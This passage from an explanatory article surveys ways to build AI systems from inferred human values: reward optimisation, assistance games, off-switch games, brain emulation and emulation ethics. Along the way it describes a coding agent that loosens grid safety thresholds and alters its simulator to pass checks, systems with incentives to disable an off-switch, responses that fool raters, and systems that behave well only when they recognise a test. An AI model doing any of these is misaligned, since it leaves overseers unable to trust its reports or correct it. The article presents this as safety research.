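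*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* proposes asking someone to make many comparisons about things they value, and seeing when further answers stop improving predictions of their choices. With about 10 dimensions, this should happen after roughly 150 comparisons, according to the post. The people studied by Eldagla and colleagues typically made more comparisons than that, and personal data didn't improve the predictions at all, but they were comparing chatbot responses.

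Researchers could improve on this by asking about real sacrifices in different parts of life. They could fit a model to a woman's choices about work and money, then use it to predict her choices about family and religion. If she repeated 85% of her answers when asked again, and a model with 10 dimensions predicted 83% of her choices in the new areas, that would be strong evidence that a few dimensions can describe what she cares about. If every new area of life required new dimensions, that would be evidence against the idea.

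Researchers could test how much a short profile depends on its reader's background knowledge by giving the same profile to two language models, one of them trained on text with every discussion of religion removed. Suppose the profile describes a woman as a devout Catholic. If only the other model could predict whether she would work on Good Friday, the profile would be short because it relies on what that model learned about religion in training.

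Simulated animals could show how much of an adult's values comes from experience. Researchers could give a hundred of them identical innate drives, raise them in different surroundings, then teach them all the same facts about a new environment and fit a reward function to each. If the animals wanted the same things, a description of their drives would be enough. If they wanted different things, the description would also have to include something about how each one grew up.

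On de Font-Reaulx's view, if Miriam learns that the vaccine doesn't work against this year's flu, its value to her should fall from 1 to 0, whereas a model that treats vaccination as a reward in itself predicts no change. Researchers could test many of the things she values this way, by asking what she believes each one leads to and then seeing how she reacts to news that it doesn't. A description of what she cares about would have to list separately the things she still valued after such news, which might include her friends and her football team.

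## How could an inferred objective be used to build an AI system, and what goes wrong?

Suppose researchers have inferred a reward function for Anna from a simulation of her, and that it is mostly right. The obvious use is to train an AI system by reinforcement learning to maximize that reward. If all went well, the system would pursue what Anna cares about and plan better than she does.

Developers already train language models in roughly this way with RLHF, where the reward comes from people's choices between responses. IRL plays a smaller part. The experiments on recovered rewards showed that developers don't need IRL to reproduce a model's behaviour, so for now it mainly gives them a reward they can inspect, edit and combine with others.

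### What optimisation does to small errors

A system that is better at maximising a reward function is also better at finding flaws in that function. Suppose 1 plan in 1,000 exploits a flaw in Anna's inferred reward function, which gives such plans a reward of 100 although they are worth −50 to her. The function scores all other plans correctly, and none of them is worth more than 10. The average error over all plans is only 0.15.

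Suppose one plan in 1,000 is flawed but gets a higher score from the inferred reward function than any sound plan. A system that considers 10 random plans and picks the one with the highest score has about a 1% chance of picking a flawed plan. If it considers 10,000, it will almost certainly pick a flawed one. Testing the reward function with a weak system would therefore give little warning of what a strong system would do with the same function. The problem is worse if the reward function fails to transfer to new environments, because a capable system may create situations unlike any in the data used to infer it.

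An inferred reward function can also leave out something a person values. If the air is equally clean wherever Anna goes, her choices don't show how much she values clean air, and a reward function fitted to them may ignore it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens when a system pursues an incomplete reward. In the model, a person values several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. The system's reward covers only some of these attributes, and the system keeps raising that reward as far as it can.

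For example, suppose Anna has 16 waking hours a day. She works for 4, spends 8 with friends and wastes 4 in traffic. She values income and friendship, and doubling the hours she gives to either is worth one point to her:

utility = log₂(hours of work) + log₂(hours with friends)

The AI system's reward includes only the first term. As the system reorganises her life, this happens:

| Hours of work | Hours with friends | System's reward | Anna's utility |
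|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| 8 | 8 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 12 | 4 | 3.58 | 5.58 |
| 15 | 1 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| 15.9 | 0.1 | 3.99 | 0.67 |
| 15.999 | 0.001 | 4.00 | −5.97 |

At first the system helps by eliminating the traffic. After that, extra hours of work have to come from her time with friends. Near the end, halving that time again lowers her utility by almost a point and hardly raises the reward, but the system does it anyway, and her utility has no lower limit.

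Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimising any incomplete reward of this kind eventually drives utility below any level one cares to name, whatever algorithm the system uses, under two conditions:

- For any level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, any change that goes far enough is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can make this true. If an hour of work and an hour with friends were always worth the same to Anna, the condition would fail, and swapping one for the other would do no harm.
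- The attributes that the reward omits can fall low enough. If something guaranteed Anna an hour a day with her friends, her utility would not drop below 3.91 once the system had used up the wasted time.

They also analysed remedies, one of which is to forbid the system from changing anything its reward omits. The system would then stop at 8 hours of work and 8 with friends, which is the best possible division of Anna's day. But the designer has to protect many things without knowing what they are. Researchers have tried to do this by penalising any large change to the world, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect it to remain hard to do reliably.

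Another remedy is for the person to give the system a new reward at regular intervals, each time covering whatever would currently benefit her most for the resources it takes. For Anna, that is whichever activity has fewer hours. This guarantees some improvement if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how quickly she can respond. If the system might waste resources, for instance by cutting hours of friendship to gain a second of work, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

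Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state if utility and the resource limit are smooth and have suitable curvature. Updating also requires a system that lets people change its reward.

### How much would a safe reward have to specify?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's preferences a reward must contain to be safe. They study rewards that depend only on outcomes, not on how the system brought them about. In one example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so its code still passes.

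Their benchmark is a system that knows nothing about the world or about people's preferences. A robot with an untrained network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A system that understood the world perfectly and maximised an arbitrary reward would be much worse, because it would rearrange the world to suit a meaningless measure. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two levels, and prove that avoiding catastrophe requires

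information in the reward ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the highest probability with which a capable system could bring about any one specific outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is a Kullback-Leibler divergence that grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p appears because most safe outcomes a designer could list would turn out to be unattainable, so the list must include many alternatives.

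Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, the figure for an arbitrary reward is 0.001, and p is one in a billion. D is then about 4 bits. The reward must therefore contain at least 4 billion bits of information about people's preferences, or 500 megabytes, which is two-thirds of the human genome's maximum capacity. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a realistic coding agent would need far more, perhaps terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes.

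These numbers depend on a strong assumption of independence. In the main theorem, learning that one outcome is good gives no information about the value of any other. An extended version gives every outcome in a group the same value, but the groups are still independent of each other. People's values don't seem to work like this, since many follow from others, as in de Font-Reaulx's example of Miriam and the flu. The theorem largely assumes that there is no compact description of what people care about, so it doesn't rule one out.

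Marklund and colleagues also prove that a modest amount of information can be useful if the system optimises less hard. They add a penalty for moving away from the harmless benchmark policy. Under a mild condition, some combination of reward and penalty strength leads to better results than the benchmark, however few bits the designer provides. The penalty in RLHF works in a similar way. However, a restrained system may miss the best plans.

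### Letting the system stay uncertain

A system could assign a probability to each plausible reward function, rather than committing to one, and update those probabilities as it works. Researchers study this as an assistance game, in which a person and an AI system share a reward function but only the person knows what it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called the idea cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016. Unlike in ordinary IRL, the person can act to inform the system, and the system can ask questions.

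"The Off-Switch Game" (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that uncertainty about what a person wants can make a system accept being stopped. Suppose a system is considering booking Anna a holiday. It estimates a 60% chance that the holiday is worth 10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Booking without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the system proposes the holiday first, Anna will veto it if it is worth −10 to her, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

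The system has less reason to defer if Anna makes mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer more than 40% of the time, booking without asking has the higher expected value. If the system is certain of what she wants, it gains nothing by asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds that when the person and the system have different information, the system can have an incentive to disable its off-switch even if the person is perfectly rational. The argument also assumes that the system already aims to serve the person, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls achieving this a difficult open problem.

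A system can also be impossible to correct because it misreads the corrections. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot taking turns to build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other. The person has to put the next block at the side to build shape X, but can put it at the side or on top to build shape Y. The person wants X, but the robot starts out 75% confident that they want Y.

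The person puts a block at the side. The robot uses ordinary IRL and assumes that someone who wanted Y would do this half the time, so it calculates

P(X) = (0.25 × 1) / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

The robot still thinks Y is more likely and finishes building it. If the person had put the block on top, the robot would have been certain that they wanted Y. Either way, the person can't get X. This happens whenever the robot's initial probability for X is below one-third, however rational it believes the person to be.

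The researchers' solution is to build a robot that expects people to choose informative actions. Someone who wanted Y would put the block on top, because that removes all doubt, so the robot takes a block at the side as a sign that the person wants X. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the best possible strategy for games in which a single well-chosen action can reveal the goal. Critics worry that the robot will make mistakes if people don't try to be informative. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the approach at least makes the robot respond more to what people do, which gives people more control.

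### Assistance games in practice

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only for problems with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game in the video game Minecraft with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. Both earn a point for each correct change and lose one for each mistake.

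A standard reinforcement learning algorithm failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a search algorithm uses these predictions to plan.

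Laidlaw and colleagues compared the assistant with one trained to imitate a human expert, using a simulated builder:

| Assistant | Builder's actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate an expert assistant | 241 | 3% |
| Trained in the assistance game | 179 | 26% |

Real players rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player removed one block, the assistant removed the other extra blocks.

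The assistant trained with a simulated builder, so it depended on a good simulation of a person. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight simulations. The two that assumed players maximise their reward predicted real players' actions badly and built much too fast. The best one combined planning with imitation of five people, recorded over 18 sessions. A building game is a favourable case because the researchers could score every block and had a collection of houses to use as possible goals, while no such collection exists for what people want from life.

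The researchers also sketch how to train language models this way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end of the conversation whether the assistant had completed it. In RLHF, a response can earn a high reward by fooling the person rating it, but here fooling the simulated user would earn nothing because the judge would know the task. The assistant would also have a reason to ask questions, which it lacks when people rate one response at a time.

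Other researchers are applying this reasoning to language models that act on a user's behalf. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats a conversation as an assistance game in which the assistant must decide whether a question is worth asking. Suppose Anna asks for "the usual hotel", the assistant is 70% sure which one she means, and she would lose 50 points from a wrong booking. She would lose 0.3 × 50 = 15 points on average if the assistant guessed, so it should ask if the interruption would lose her fewer points than that. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores a question by how much the answer raises the model's probability for the user's true goal. Without such a signal, models tend to ask safe, generic questions.

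*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assistance games assume a person has a utility function and treat only which one it is as uncertain. Suppose Anna has never thought about whether she would want to live to 200, and her answer would depend on how the conversation went. A system built as an assistance game would treat her answer as evidence of a preference she already had. Asking her more questions would make the system more confident in its estimate of that preference, but no more correct.

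### Installing human drives, with some left out

Steven Byrnes proposes copying the innate circuits that he thinks human values develop from, rather than the values themselves. He wants researchers to work out the circuits behind human social instincts so that developers can build suitable versions into AI systems. He thinks neuroscientists have written thousands of papers about how the brain learns from rewards, but almost none about what its reward function is.

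Mineault and colleagues see some safety benefits in rewards modelled on human ones. In a well-known thought experiment, a superintelligent AI system told to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people. If satisfying its drives weakened them, as drinking weakens thirst, each further paperclip would bring it less reward. A built-in concern for others would deter it from causing suffering, and a drive to explore safely would deter it from drastic, irreversible changes.

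Developers would leave out the drives behind aggression, power-seeking and sycophancy, but the good and bad parts of the inferred reward function may be hard to separate. Byrnes connects the enforcement of social norms and the pursuit of status to a single drive for approval. A developer who removed that drive to prevent status-seeking might also lose the respect for norms. Someone would also have to decide which drives were undesirable, and the reward function can't settle that because it includes the drives in question.

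As with the finches and their tutors, what a system came to want would depend on its upbringing as well as its drives, and its upbringing would be very different from a human child's. Byrnes recognises a related problem with concepts. A system might learn to value being helpful, but people are unsure whether it is helpful to talk a religious fundamentalist out of a false belief. Byrnes says he has no great ideas for getting a system to extend its concepts to such cases in ways people would endorse.

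Another question is whether an AI system should share human objectives at all. A system with Anna's drives would want food and friends, or some equivalent, for itself, whereas an assistant would want Anna to have them. Mineault and colleagues warn that competition within the same niche can lead to conflict or domination, as it has in evolutionary history. They would prefer people and AI systems to have complementary roles, which may require different values.

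Human values are also an imperfect model to copy. Mineault and colleagues point out that people wage war, favour their own groups and are easy to manipulate, and that even choosing an exemplary person such as Gandhi would raise hard philosophical questions. Averaging the reward functions of many people doesn't easily solve the problem. If half of them want Liverpool to win and half want Everton to win, the average reward function assigns the same reward to either team winning, although everyone in the group has a preference.

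### Using the objective only as a check

Developers could avoid some of these problems by using inferred objectives only to check a system, not to train it. They would train the system by other means, fit a reward function to its behaviour, and compare that function with the reward they intended or with one inferred for the people it serves. They could then test the system in the situations where the two functions disagree most. An error in either function might cause a false alarm or hide a problem, but no system would be searching for ways to exploit it.

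The experiments on recovering language models' rewards suggest that such audits are possible, at least for small models and recent training. The audits' main weakness is that a fitted reward function describes only the behaviour the auditors observed. If a system behaved well whenever it recognised a test, its fitted reward would look fine. An audit can also lose its value if developers keep retraining a system until it passes, because they are then optimising the system to pass the audit, which can include exploiting the audit's flaws.

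### Asking what a person would conclude

In 2012, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to specify a goal that doesn't depend on what a person currently wants. He called it a formalization of indirect normativity, meaning that the designer specifies a procedure for finding the right goal instead of the goal itself. In outline, it has four steps:

1. Collect detailed data about a person, such as recordings of their brain and behaviour.
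2. Define a mathematical model of the person as the simplest process that explains the data.
3. Define an imaginary environment in which the modelled person has a very long time to think, along with powerful computers and other help.
4. Make the AI system's goal the utility function that the person would eventually write down.

The definition is mathematical, so an AI system could reason about the simulation's result without running it, just as people know that 7^1000 is odd without writing it out. Even a rough estimate could be useful. A system might not know what Anna would decide about art or religion after a million years of thought, but it could be fairly sure that she wouldn't decide to kill everyone.

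The proposal doesn't need to separate a person's goals from her mistakes, because she does that herself. However, it relies heavily on the model of the person. The simplest process that explains the recordings might be something other than the person, or it might match her on the recordings but diverge from her after a year of simulated life. Small errors could also accumulate over a million years.

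A perfect model might not lead to a good answer either. Someone alone with a computer for that long could go mad, become obsessed with a bad argument or stop caring about the people outside. The order in which someone considers questions can affect their conclusions, so different versions of the environment could produce different goals. A designer would have to choose a version, and that choice would partly determine what the AI system did.

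### Imitating the person instead of extracting a goal

If a simulated person could be trusted to choose the goal, perhaps it could also pursue that goal itself. The 2025 post *Alignment as uploading with more steps* argues that an emulation of a person is the only convincing example of an agent that is more capable than the person and shares their values. An emulation could think faster than the original, and most people's emulations would presumably care at least a little about the person they came from.

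The post also suggests that emulating the user may be unavoidable. A person's values may be about as complicated as their mind, so that the only way to evaluate them exactly is to run the mind. A successful assistance-game system would then have to model its user in such detail that the model contained an emulation. Many values also refer to the person who holds them. The post gives the example of wanting to spend the next ten thousand years solving mathematical problems, a wish that would not be met if a machine solved them instead.

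Without a brain scan, developers would have to train a program to imitate the person. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter have argued that imitation learning probably doesn't threaten human survival, although a later paper by Cohen and colleagues was more pessimistic about how well imitators generalise. One worry is that predicting someone's actions is harder than producing them. A program that predicts a person well might therefore be a different and more intelligent mind playing the part, and it might behave differently from the person in new situations.

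The post proposes making prediction easier by giving the program recordings of the person's brain. Early in training, the recordings would be recent enough to almost reveal the person's next action. Later in training, they would be increasingly out of date, so the program would have to learn how the person thinks. The developers would start with an untrained network, which would be unlikely to become much more intelligent than the person. They would also need to control the person's surroundings carefully, or the program would have to learn to predict the outside world too.

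*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a similar idea. Its participants thought that a network trained to predict brain activity would be somewhat better than one trained to predict words, but could still generalise wrongly. An emulation built from a detailed scan depends less on how a network generalises, because its behaviour follows from the brain's physical structure. However, one participant estimated that scanning a human brain in ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each, or $120 billion. X-ray imaging might reduce the equipment cost to about $3 billion, but only if the shapes of neurons and synapses reveal enough about the proteins in their membranes.

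Readers of the post on uploading raised objections that would apply even to a perfect emulation:

- **Bad people.** Some people are cruel or want to control everyone else, and a faithful emulation would be too. The author's plan is to emulate many people, who would restrain the worst among them as people do now.
- **Competition.** A company willing to build alien minds, with a working memory of a million items instead of about seven, might outcompete one that used only emulations. The author accepts that imitation has a large cost in performance and hopes that regulation or further research could make up for it.
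- **Changing values.** A fast emulation could live through centuries while its original aged by a year, and come to want things the original would find horrifying. The author replied that people usually endorse how their values have changed. The reader thought this was mostly because people judge the change by their new values.
- **Power.** Whoever owned the servers could do anything to the emulations on them without being detected. The author agreed that this needs a plan but expected people to make one as the technology approached.

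An emulation keeps the parts of a person that don't fit into any reward function, but it also keeps their mistakes, and running it faster doesn't improve its judgment. Extracting a reward function instead leaves out the mistakes but may also leave out something important. The two approaches could be combined by having emulations supervise a more capable system and update its reward, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy. That would work only if the system changed the world slowly enough for the emulations to keep up.

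### What researchers would owe to an emulated person

An experimenter can restart a simulated forager, show it false situations and read its internal states without much ethical concern, but an emulated person might be conscious. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) illustrate what aligning such a being would involve by imagining Emma, an emulation that a company builds in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company tests her in fake environments, erases her memory after each test and adjusts her brain whenever she makes an undesirable choice. It then sells the labour of her copies.

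Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which the company plausibly wrongs Emma: how it creates her, destroying copies of her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, watching her, exploiting her, confining her, stunting her abilities and denying her a political voice. Several of these are standard parts of inferring an objective from a simulation. Restoring a saved state erases whatever the simulated person has experienced since the save. Staging a dangerous choice usually requires deceiving the person, and recording every internal signal is total surveillance.

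One reply is that Emma's life could still be good overall, particularly if the company gave her a lot of pleasure to make up for the harm. Bradley and Saad answer that doing someone a favour doesn't generally make it acceptable to harm them, and that pleasure for one copy can't compensate another that the company has deleted. They also doubt that companies would pay for it, since most people who buy meat choose a cheaper product over meat from an animal that had a good life. They think developers should delay creating such beings until they have resolved these problems, though they don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible.

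Consent might answer some of the objections. Anna could agree in advance to let researchers emulate her for an hour, ask about her values and then pause the emulation. But the emulated Anna might change her mind once she woke up, and it is unclear whether the original Anna's consent would bind her. Defining a goal by what Anna would conclude avoids this problem if the AI system only reasons about her, but a system that reasoned in enough detail might end up simulating her anyway.

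Brain emulation research could also do harm long before anyone emulates a person. Critics argue that scientists will learn how parts of the brain work well before they can copy a whole one. AI developers could use that knowledge to build more capable systems that have none of a person's values. On this view, emulation research does more harm than good until it fully succeeds, which may never happen. Using machine learning to fill gaps in the brain data would increase the risk, because it is easier to find a component that works than one that works the way the human original did.

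How much this matters depends on the type of research and on what AI developers already know. Mapping the brain's wiring reveals less about how to build a capable AI system than working out the brain's learning algorithm would, so some people who share the concern still support mapping. Work on innate drives may also be relatively safe, because it is about what the brain rewards, not how it learns. If developers build very capable AI without help from neuroscience, partial emulations will add little to what they know, but there may also be too little time to finish a complete emulation.
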